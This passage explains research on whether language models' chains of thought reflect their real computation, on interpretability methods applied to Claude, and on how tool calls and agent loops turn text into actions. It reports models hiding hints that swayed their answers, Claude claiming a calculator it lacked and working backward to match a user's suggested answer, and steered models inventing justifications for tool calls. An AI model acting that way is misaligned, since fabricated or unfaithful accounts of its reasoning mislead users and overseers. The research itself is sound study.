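In large models, nobody can check every line of the chain against a known algorithm, but an experimenter can alter a step and watch the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this for reasoning models on school and competition mathematics. (They are a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who trained a model on letter strings.) They changed the numbers in a step slightly, cut off the chain there, appended a phrase that prompts for the final result, and read off the probability of the model's original answer $y^*$. They then did the same with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too:

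$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac12\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

Here $C$ is the earlier chain, $s$ is the step, and $C'$ and $s'$ are the altered versions. Suppose the step is "340 + 68 = 408". With the earlier steps intact, altering this step lowers the probability of 408 from 0.99 to 0.97. With the earlier steps altered, it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.20. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.16. The second term matters because a long chain often repeats itself, so a step can seem unused just because another one contains the same number.

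The team counted a step as "decorative" if its score was 0.005 or less. By that measure, nearly 60% of the steps Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B wrote on a standard mathematics benchmark were decorative, as were nearly 30% of those from Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Influence varied greatly between steps. In a 7-billion-parameter model working on competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

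These figures probably overstate how much of the chain is useless. The method forces an answer immediately after the altered step. Early in a chain, the model may not yet be able to reach the answer with either the original or the altered step, so the step scores low even if the rest of the chain builds on it. Later steps did score higher on average. The method also tests steps by altering numbers, which is a poor test of a step that contributes by choosing an approach.

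Accuracy barely changed when the lowest-scoring half of the steps was deleted and the model was given the rest. But the remaining steps may already contain the results of the deleted ones. For example, "17 × 20 = 340" can be deleted from a finished calculation without harm if "340 + 68" is still there, even though the writer needed the first line to produce the second.

A training experiment avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Nvidia model on 300 of its own chains with the low-scoring half removed, then had it write new chains from the beginning. It kept its 88% accuracy on mathematics problems and used an average of 488 tokens instead of 732, a reduction of a third. (The paper gives the reduction as 66%, which does not match these figures.) So this model did not need about a third of what it had been writing. The rest may well have been necessary, since other ways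 of shortening the chains reduced accuracy on the same problems.

### The hint test

A written step can change the answer and still misrepresent how the model reached it. To test for this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "a professor thinks the answer is 418". If the model answers 408 without the hint and 418 with it, the hint probably caused the change. The disclosure rate is the share of such cases in which the chain of thought mentions the hint. If 30 answers in 100 switch to the hinted option and 9 of those 30 chains mention the hint, the rate is 30%.

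Turpin and co-authors used planted cues of this kind in 2023 and found that models could follow a cue without mentioning it in their explanations. Researchers at Anthropic ran the hint test on reasoning models in 2025 and again found omissions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study as finding that reinforcement learning made chains more faithful at first, but that the improvement levelled off before they were fully faithful.

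If a chain omits a hint that influenced the answer, the chain is incomplete, but its steps may still have mattered. For example, the hint may have made the model more likely to write 17 × 4 = 78, and the model may then have used 78 in a sum to get 418. Every step in that chain would have helped produce the answer, even though the chain left out the reason for the error. Some answers also change only because of random sampling, and experimenters need repeated runs to find out how many.

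The rate also covers only questions whose answers a hint can change, which may be the ones the model was least sure of. A planted hint is an unusual kind of influence, and a model that always mentions professors' opinions could still omit other influences that nobody tested.

An average rate also doesn't settle whether a particular chain is faithful. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, make this general point about experiments that alter chains. They also object to treating wrong steps as a sign of unfaithfulness, because validity and faithfulness are separate properties. Their detector compares the sentences of a chain with an approximate map of the network's computation. Such a detector still needs examples labelled faithful or unfaithful, and people have to base those labels on signs they can observe.

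### When the answer comes before the explanation

Boppana and colleagues asked how early in the chain a model has its answer. They studied DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS on multiple-choice questions, and predicted the model's final choice from partial chains in three ways:

- A probe predicted the choice from the network's internal activity up to that point.
- The researchers cut the chain short and made the model answer immediately.
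- A second language model read the chain so far and reported which answer it had indicated, if any.

If the first two methods find the answer long before the reader does, the model is writing as though the answer were still undecided. The researchers call such text performative.

The gap was large on MMLU, a benchmark of mostly factual questions. The probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, while the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps, all three began near chance and improved gradually. For R1, the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose along the chain differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so its chains still lagged well behind its internal state on hard questions.

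In one MMLU example, R1 had to identify what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's final choice with over 90% confidence before the chain began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading did not change.

Another question was about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's prediction was at first the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence in that answer rose as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 mentioned a difference between the two versions, and both the chain and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

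A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. That is less of a worry here, because the model could already give its final choice when forced to answer early. The probe can also be used to shorten chains. Stopping R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence kept 97% of the accuracy with half the tokens, so even on hard questions, much of the chain came after the answer was available.

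The same study is relevant to the dispute over "aha" moments. The researchers marked the places where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or wrote that it had realised something. There were 20 such places per thousand steps in the 215 of 522 MMLU responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, and 45 per thousand in the others. That ratio of about two to one is too small to support the claim in the paper's summary that these moments appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief.

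The timing gave mixed evidence of a closer link. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a sudden change in the probe's reading as in other stretches. That pattern didn't appear on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the written reconsideration tended to come before the change. The results also varied considerably with the chosen window and threshold. I think it's fair to conclude that R1 backtracks more when it is uncertain, but it's much harder to tell whether a particular "wait" marks a change of mind. Harder questions could by themselves produce both the uncertainty and the backtracking.

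### Decisions about tools

A model may simply recall the answer to a factual question, but a choice about what to do seems more likely to involve deliberation. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's choice between replying in words and making a tool call, which means writing a command for another program to run. They tested two small reasoning models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on two sets of requests.

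Before the model had written any of its chain of thought, a simple probe could predict whether the model would call a tool. The probe's score is how often it ranks a random case that ended in a tool call above a random case that didn't, so chance is 50%. It scored over 90% in all four combinations of model and test set, and over 95% in three. Its accuracy dipped early in the chain and returned to nearly 100% by the end. Its predictions before and after the chain agreed more than 80% of the time.

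The probe may have detected whether a tool fitted the request, rather than a decision already made. Many of the requests came with a tool that plainly fitted or plainly didn't, so detecting the fit would be enough to predict the decision well. In up to a fifth of cases, the probe's prediction and the final decision disagreed, and the chain of thought may have changed the outcome.

To test for a causal link, the researchers took the average internal activity before tool calls, subtracted the average before replies without one, and added a multiple of the difference to the network's activity:

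$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{tool}} - \mu_{\text{no tool}})$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative one pushes it away. According to the paper's summary, these pushes changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test set. At the strongest setting, with the chain of thought switched on, the range was 11% to 79%. A push in an unrelated direction changed no decisions, so the effect was not due to general disruption.

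One user asked the smaller model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it had no way to play music and told the user so. With steering, it wrote about the same mismatch, but added that setting the volume might be what the user wanted, and set it to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in the chains. For the smaller model on one test set, their labels matched in 58 cases where steering had produced a tool call. In 53 of these, both labels indicated that the chain contained invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

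Those invented justifications are good evidence that a chain can rationalise a choice that something else caused. The experiment is weaker evidence that the choice came first, because the researchers computed the push from activity before the chain but kept applying it while the model wrote. The push could therefore also have changed the decision by altering the chain sentence by sentence. The smaller model was easier to steer with its chain on than with it off, which would not happen if the chain merely reported a settled decision. The strongest push towards a tool call changed 62% of decisions with the chain and 29% without it on one test set, and 53% and 27% on the other.

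### What to call the tokens, and whether to trust them

Kambhampati and colleagues cite the maze experiments in arguing that researchers should stop calling these tokens "reasoning" or "thinking". They reject the idea that a user can judge an answer by reading the chain of thought. They don't object to research into how the tokens help the model, and they accept that a passage may happen to correspond to what the network is doing. They exclude tool calls from the argument, because the program that receives a tool call has to interpret it.

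They also put Kambhampati's idea that the chain works as added input into a formula. For a task $T$, some added text $PA$ raises the chance of a correct solution:

$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{solved} \mid T)$$

This inequality can hold even if $PA$ is unreadable. They call the idea speculative, and it is very general, since both correct working and nonsense could satisfy the inequality. To explain anything, the idea would have to predict which additions help.

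The group's strongest practical argument is that seeing a chain of thought can lead people to trust a wrong answer. In an experiment by members of the group, people saw a model's answers to questions they couldn't check themselves, either alone or with the chain or a summary of it. Seeing the chain made them more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct. In another of the group's studies, R1's long chains were the best material for training smaller models, but people rated them lowest for interpretability. The group therefore recommends checking the solution itself.

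The main reply is that these findings come mostly from tasks a model could do with little or no chain. Qwen3-8B already solved nearly all the Wilson mazes after training on paths alone, and R1 could give most of its MMLU answers at the start of its chain. On such tasks the answer can be independent of the chain, so what the model writes there need not reflect how it reaches the answer. When a task takes more steps than a single pass through the layers can perform, as in the cup puzzle with a thousand swaps, some of the tokens have to carry intermediate results. R1's gradual progress on GPQA-Diamond is what we would expect if this reply is right.

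The reply convinces me that the chain helps produce the answer. It gives less support to the claim that the chain is faithful, because a model may need its chain for the arithmetic and still leave out the hint that sent it towards 418. It also doesn't guarantee that people can read the tokens the answer depends on. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, an early version of R1, trained only by reinforcement learning, mixed English and Chinese in its chains. When DeepSeek retrained it to write readable English, its answers became less accurate.

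## What happens inside the network before it answers?

A chain of thought can leave out what determined the answer, and many answers come without one, so researchers also look inside the network. They find an internal representation of an intermediate step, such as "Texas" in a question about Dallas, replace it with another, and check whether the answer changes as it should if the proposed mechanism is correct. Much of this work comes from Anthropic, which studied its own Claude models.

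### Layers, activations and features

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer in the transformer's stack adds its result to that vector, and a fixed matrix converts the final vector into the token scores. The values the network computes along the way are called activations.

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single neuron's activation is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that become active when the text involves a particular concept. A feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can strengthen the concept by adding that direction to the activation vector, or weaken it by subtracting the direction.

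Finding a Texas feature doesn't show that the network uses it, and the probes that read R1's answer early have the same limitation. An intervention can settle this, and Studdiford and Lupyan used one on content-sensitive neurons. Suppose the vector contains 5 units of the Texas direction and 0.5 of the California direction. The experimenter swaps the two amounts, changes nothing else and runs the remaining layers. If the network looks up the capital of whichever state this part of the vector represents, it should now answer "Sacramento". If it only has a stored link from "Dallas" to "Austin", the swap should make little difference.

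Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. To find features, they trained a replacement model that imitates the original's neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, up to the output token. Because the tracing describes the replacement, it yields only hypotheses about Claude, which the team tested by intervening on Claude itself.

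### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Or it could have learned from similar sentences that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, while the features that lead Claude to name a capital hardly changed. Claude then named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features in the Dallas question with California features taken from the same question about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

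"Texas" therefore affects the answer here, although the model never writes it. A stored link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the change, because the prompt still contained "Dallas".

The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly, so a shortcut and a two-step inference ran in parallel and gave the same answer. Each of the two steps is itself a retrieved fact, as a defender of the approximate retrieval view could point out. But people who answer this question also recall two facts, and the inference consists in using the first to look up the second.

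### Adding 36 and 59

Claude adds two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59 by combining two calculations. One group of features estimates the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. Another group finds the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Claude has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have, but Lindsey and colleagues found no sign that it uses the school method of carrying the one.

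When a user asked how it had got 95, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same two paths, so Claude had described a valid way to add but not the one the network used. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do sums through whatever adjustments improved its predictions.

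Claude wrote this explanation after giving its answer. If it had written the same lines first, it could have used the carried 1 in the next step, so this case doesn't show that written arithmetic has no effect on the answer.

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text with no plus sign. It became active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It also helped Claude predict 1995 as the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude predicted 1998.

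A component that does the same work in so many settings is hard to explain as stored sentences. It is closer to the general methods that Block contrasted with his lookup table, although it contains a small table.

### Working backward from a suggested answer

The same model also imitates calculation. Lindsey and colleagues compared a problem requiring the square root of 0.64, which Claude can work out, with problems requiring the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. In the first case, the tracing showed Claude actually computed the square root of 64 to get its answer.

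On a cosine problem with no suggested answer, Claude wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none. The tracing showed no calculation, and Claude was apparently guessing. The researchers note that Claude may have done some computing their method can't detect.

In another version, Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Inside the network, features for the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed into features for dividing 4 by 5. Claude had worked out which cosine would lead to the user's answer and presented it as the result of a calculation. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved its answer away from 0.8.

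The team then varied the suggested answer. On the cosine problem, the chain of thought ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. On the square-root problem, Claude always computed the root of 64 as 8 and reached the right answer, sometimes after a passage of second-guessing.

Dividing 4 by 5 was a correct inference, so some reasoning did take place. The model was working out how to reach the user's answer, but it wrote this up as reasoning about a cosine. Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku "reasons" in its chain of thought therefore depends on the problem. A reader who saw only the text would have trouble telling the two cases apart, because both contain a plausible number followed by correct arithmetic.

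### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those successes. The examples show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes uses two-step inference and sometimes works backward from a hint, but they don't show how often. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find when they chose the hint problems, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for has a harder task.

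The replacement model only approximates the original, so the team fills the gap with error terms that nobody can interpret, then prunes the results and groups related features by hand. The network's attention layers determine which earlier tokens each token draws on. The method takes this as given, so it can't explain why Claude used the user's suggestion.

Intervening on the original model addresses the most serious worry, that the mechanism exists only in the replacement model. But some interventions had to be unnaturally strong. For example, to make Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their usual activity. Such an intervention shows that a representation can change the answer, though other mechanisms may normally help produce it.

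### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs no replacement model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for directions in the activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. They applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

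$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one. The derivative, called a Jacobian, is a grid of numbers that describes how a tiny change in the first vector would shift the second. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over positions and a thousand prompts. To read an activation, the researchers then calculate

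$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$J_\ell$ translates the vector into the terms of the final layer, and "norm" rescales it. The fixed matrix $W_U$ then produces token scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities, which give a ranked list of words.

The averaging is meant to separate a concept from its use in any one prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, the representation of "spider" pushes the model towards saying "8". Averaged over a thousand varied prompts, that effect should largely disappear, leaving the general tendency to say "spider" where the word fits.

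The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at every layer. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. "J-space" is the paper's term for the part of an activation that such a small set can reproduce. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

### Reading and swapping unspoken steps

To exchange two concepts, the researchers use a general form of the swap between Texas and California:

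$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

$V$ contains the two directions, $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, which measures how much of each is present in $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. In the Texas example, $c$ is (5, 0.5) and $\sigma(c)$ is (0.5, 5). Everything outside the two directions stays the same. The lens picked up the following words before the swap:

| Task | Read inside the network | Swapped for | Change in the output |
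|---|---|---|---|
| Complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" | spider | ant | 8 became 6 |
| Add a rhyming line to "The soldier marched into the night" | fight | light | "coming fight" became "morning light" |
| Give the opposite of 小 (small) in Chinese | big, bigger | long, longer | 大 (big) became 长 (long) |
| Choose A or B again after a good result from A | repeat | switch | A became B |

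In the rhyme, the swap changed "coming" to "morning" before the model reached the end of the line. Claude was choosing earlier words to fit a rhyme it had not yet written. Although the model outputs one token at a time, this example shows that its computation can take later words into account.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran the test on 50 two-step factual questions, replacing each intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

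Swapping the intermediate concept, such as the animal, took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the network represents the animal first and works out the number of legs from it. If swapping the animals worked only because the "spider" direction contained some "8" and the "ant" direction some "6", it would exchange the answers directly, and both swaps should work at the same depth.

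Another experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. The researchers built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, although it made up about 10–15% of the representation. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also held the J-space part at its original value.

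Arithmetic is the clearest example of several steps occurring in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 writes only "49". The lens shows 21 reaching the top of the list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 in the last few layers. Separate interventions confirmed that these depths matter to the calculation.

To test whether different operations can use the same representation, the researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of France with that of China as it answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Claude gave the answer for China each time. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the standard swap worked 76 times and a swap of double strength worked 101 times. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions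 used for number words may not match well how it represents them.

### What the model loses without the J-space

The researchers then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active word directions at each token, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking the answer. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

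Sonnet 4.5 could still write fluently, classify a text's sentiment and find an answer in a passage, and it did about as well as before on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. It did much worse at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, translating and writing sonnets, and fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5.

On grade-school mathematics problems, suppression hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance much more when it had to answer at once than when it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. This supports the view that a written chain can carry intermediate results, and the evidence comes from a large commercial model instead of a small one trained on mazes.

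An experiment with a Spanish passage showed that the network can use the same information in two ways. When the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the network and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

According to the paper, the tasks that survive are automatic and those that suffer require flexible reasoning. This division is not always intuitive. For example, trivia questions suffered, while MMLU, which also tests factual knowledge, survived. The researchers suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then automatic tasks survive by definition. The collapse on two-step questions is more informative because the experimenters had classified those questions by their structure beforehand.

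They also acknowledge that the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately. It gives directions only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are noisy in about the first third of the layers. An intermediate step that doesn't appear in the list may therefore still be present in the network.

### What outside experts accepted

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues assessed the work at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of the commentators, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He had already suspected that models have a "working memory" for intermediate steps, and the work persuaded him that they do. He also reproduced its core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, which is important because outsiders can't repeat the experiments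 on Claude's own network.

Nanda considered a rival explanation for how models answer the two-step questions. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might derive a general "Frenchness" from champagne and separately work out that the answer is a capital city. It could then combine the two to get "Paris" without ever identifying France as a country. He thinks this unlikely because, at the relevant depth, swapping the intermediate concept works better than swapping the answer. But the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts he examined in Qwen, so the explanation may hold for some questions. He found the results on arithmetic and the choice between A and B harder to explain away.

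He is less convinced by the paper's finer claims about the J-space's structure. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and thinks these errors do more harm in interventions than in readings. The lens shows which values the network holds, but little about how it computes them. The sequence 21, 42, 49 doesn't show whether Claude doubled 21 with the kind of parallel paths that Haiku used for 36 + 59.

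In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space carries the hidden values of multi-step reasoning and that successive layers perform serial computations. They compare Claude's false account of how it adds numbers with the stories people invent about their own mental processes.

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, in the same collection, write that the results point strongly away from the idea that language models are stochastic parrots which only regurgitate learned associations. But they question how widely the network shares what is in the J-space, because a transformer doesn't have clearly separate modules that could all receive the same information, and many of its circuits may work without the J-space. That objection weakens the comparison with the global workspace theory of the brain but doesn't affect the swap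 results. Butlin and his co-authors are right about learned associations, but the results don't settle the separate claim by Bender and colleagues about meaning.

### How far unwritten reasoning reaches

A model can answer a two-step question about real facts from memory if its training text contained the combined answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by using invented facts. They trained models on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always in separate documents, and then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training data also included 450 worked cases with both facts and the combined answer, to teach the models to connect them. The test used 243 other cases.

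The four models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, learned the individual facts, and most could combine them accurately in a chain of thought. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

One possible cause is the order in which the layers store the facts. If a network stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10 but only identifies Hay as Russ's spouse in layer 20, it can no longer look up the birthplace. If facts were stored in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so this can't explain a complete failure. Llama also still failed when the researchers forced it to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second.

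The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. This is weak evidence of inference, because training on both facts together may just have taught the model to associate Russ with Showing. An experiment that combined invented and real facts is more convincing. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama invented facts about fictional people, such as a favourite programming language, then asked about real properties of those languages, such as who created them. No document could have connected the fictional person to the real answer. Llama answered about 20% of the questions correctly without writing a chain of thought.

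The small model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored around 64% if it had always combined the facts it recalled. It could therefore reason in two steps without writing them down, but usually didn't.

The researchers suspect that the network represents "Hay" in one form when it is about to output the name and needs another form to look up facts about Hay. Writing the name in a chain would solve the problem, because the network then receives the name as input. The later results on Claude are evidence against this explanation as a general rule. The lens finds directions by their effect on output, yet swapping "spider" for "ant" along those directions also changed the next lookup. The difficulty may be specific to facts that a model learned separately in a short round of extra training. Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial set-up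 can hide an ability and that memorised answers can exaggerate one.

Newer models do better on facts they learned in pretraining. Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of Anthropic's two-step questions without a chain of thought. Nanda, citing later measurements by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that frontier models can do two- or three-step arithmetic in a single pass. Opus 4.5's sum took three steps, and its final result topped the lens's list only in the last few layers. That leaves few layers for more sequential steps unless the earlier ones start sooner.

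## How does an interpreter turn generated text into an action?

A language model's output is text, which has no effect outside the conversation until a person or a program acts on it. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". Programs usually act on the text through tool calls. A tool call is output in a fixed format that names a function and its arguments, and an interpreter parses it and runs the function.

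### One call from start to finish

Most services hide the raw text of a tool call, but OpenAI has published the format that its open-weight GPT-OSS models use. Suppose a user asks one of them about the weather in San Francisco. The application has already put a list of available functions into the model's input. One entry, slightly simplified, is:

```
get_current_weather(location: string, format?: "celsius" | "fahrenheit")
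```

The question mark means the temperature format is optional. The list also describes each function in a line of English. The model gets only this description, and the code that fetches the weather stays in the application.

The model writes a short chain of thought about needing the function, followed by this string:

```
to=functions.get_current_weather json {"location":"San Francisco"}
```

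In the real output, special tokens separate the parts. The last one marks the end of a tool call, and when the model generates it, the program that draws the tokens stops. Until then, the model has only generated likely tokens, as it does for any other text.

A parser now splits the string into the function's name and its arguments, and a schema check compares the arguments with the declaration. `{"city":"San Francisco"}` fails because the required `location` field is missing, and `{"location":94103}` fails because the location must be text. `{"location":"Atlantis"}` passes because the schema describes only the form of the arguments.

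Developers can also prevent malformed calls instead of rejecting them. OpenAI's *function calling* describes a strict mode that keeps the arguments within the schema, and grammars that restrict what the model can send to a tool. A grammar sets the probability of any token that would break the format to zero, so the random draw can't select it.

The dispatcher then looks up the function's name and runs the matching code. OpenAI's sample dispatcher recognises `get_weather` and `send_email`, and raises an error for any other name. The code runs with the permissions of the account the application uses. A model that has no password can send email from a company's address because the application is already logged in.

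Finally, the application labels the result, `{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}`, with the function's name and appends it to the model's input. The model runs again on the longer text and can now write that San Francisco is sunny and 20 degrees.

If a chat window displays the same string instead of parsing it, the user sees the raw text and the weather service receives no request. This sometimes happens by accident. In the forum post *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer describes a program that handled several tool calls correctly, then passed one on as raw text. The surrounding software treated that text as the final answer and ended the run.

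Ordinary prose can also trigger an action if a program searches it for particular words. If a shop's software paid a refund whenever a reply contained the word "approve", the reply "I can't approve this refund" would trigger one. Anthropic advises developers who extract decisions from prose this way to use a tool call instead.

### The loop that makes an agent

An agent is a model in a loop with an interpreter:

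```
reply = model(text)
while reply contains a tool call:
    result = run(tool call)
    text = text + reply + result
    reply = model(text)
```

The loop ends when the model writes a reply without a tool call, or when it reaches a limit. For most tools, the developer's own program runs the loop and can refuse any call. For a few, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its servers, so one request can lead to several searches before the developer's program receives anything.

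The loop appends each result to the text, so an agent can build on what it has found, but mistakes also carry over into later steps. Suppose a user is flying to San José in Costa Rica and asks an agent to plan the trip. The agent requests the weather for San Jose, California. The call passes the schema check, and the weather service returns an accurate forecast for the wrong city. The agent then suggests clothes for that forecast and books a hotel in California. Each later step makes sense given the text in the model's input. With GPT-OSS, the chain of thought also stays in the input between tool calls, so any mistaken assumption the model wrote there stays too.

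An agent's errors compound like wrong moves in the Tower of Hanoi. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole run succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{run succeeds}) = p^{\,n}, \qquad 0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

If a single wrong step makes a task fail and errors are independent, an agent that gets 98% of its steps right completes about two-thirds of 20-step tasks and 13% of 100-step tasks.

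Steps in a real task are rarely independent, but not every kind of dependence changes the result. The formula requires only the probability that a step succeeds after all earlier steps have succeeded. In the San José example, one error causes five more, which makes the failed run worse but doesn't make failed runs more common.

Differences between tasks change the result. Suppose an agent gets every step right on nine tasks in ten and 80% of steps right on the tenth. Its average is still 98% per step, but it now completes about 90% of 20-step tasks because its errors are concentrated in a few of them. If its reliability instead falls as the text grows longer, long runs will do worse than we would predict from its reliability on short ones.

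The formula also counts every slip as fatal, although agents can correct some of them. If a call lacks a required argument, the application can return an error message. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude then retries two or three times before apologising to the user. For an agent that repairs three quarters of its failed steps, the calculation becomes

$$(1 - 0.02 \times 0.25)^{20} \approx 0.90$$

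An agent can recover from an error only if its input contains some sign of it. A missing argument produces an error message, but a forecast for the wrong city looks like any other forecast. The agent might notice the mistake when a flight search returns an airport in Costa Rica. It could then easily request the weather again, but it couldn't recover the money spent on a non-refundable hotel room in California. Retrying is also unlikely to help when the model tends to repeat its mistake, as GPT-5.2 did at a few positions in Checker Jumping.

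### What different interpreters can express

Interpreters differ greatly in the range of actions they make available:

| Interpreter | What the model might write | What it can bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu of functions | `submit_refund()` | The actions on the list |
| Database query | `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = 'Paris'` | Any retrieval or change that the database account permits |
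| Shell or Python runtime | `rm report.txt` | Anything a program can do with the account's permissions |
| Screen and keyboard | A click at a given position | Most things a person could do at that computer |

With a fixed menu, the developer chooses the possible actions in advance and can limit them tightly. OpenAI recommends leaving out any argument whose value the application already has. If `submit_refund()` takes no order number because the application supplies it, nothing the model writes in that call can change which order is refunded.

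An administrator can give a database account permission to read but not write, even though nobody can list every possible query in advance. Restricting a Python runtime by inspecting the code is harder, because Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no checker can predict what every possible program will do.

Users can easily underestimate how much they are allowing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on the company's coding agent, which runs commands on a programmer's computer. As of June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had given standing permission for any shell command. Another 43% had given such permission for a language runtime, for example by allowing every command that starts Python. A Python program can start shell commands, and Anthropic considers the two permissions practically equivalent.

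When a model controls a screen, the effect of a click depends on what is displayed. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes its computer and browser tools as fixed sets of functions, which include taking a screenshot and opening a web page. But a click at the same position may press "Cancel" in one window and "Delete" in another, so a developer can tell little about what the model can do from the number of functions.

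### From ReAct to a common standard

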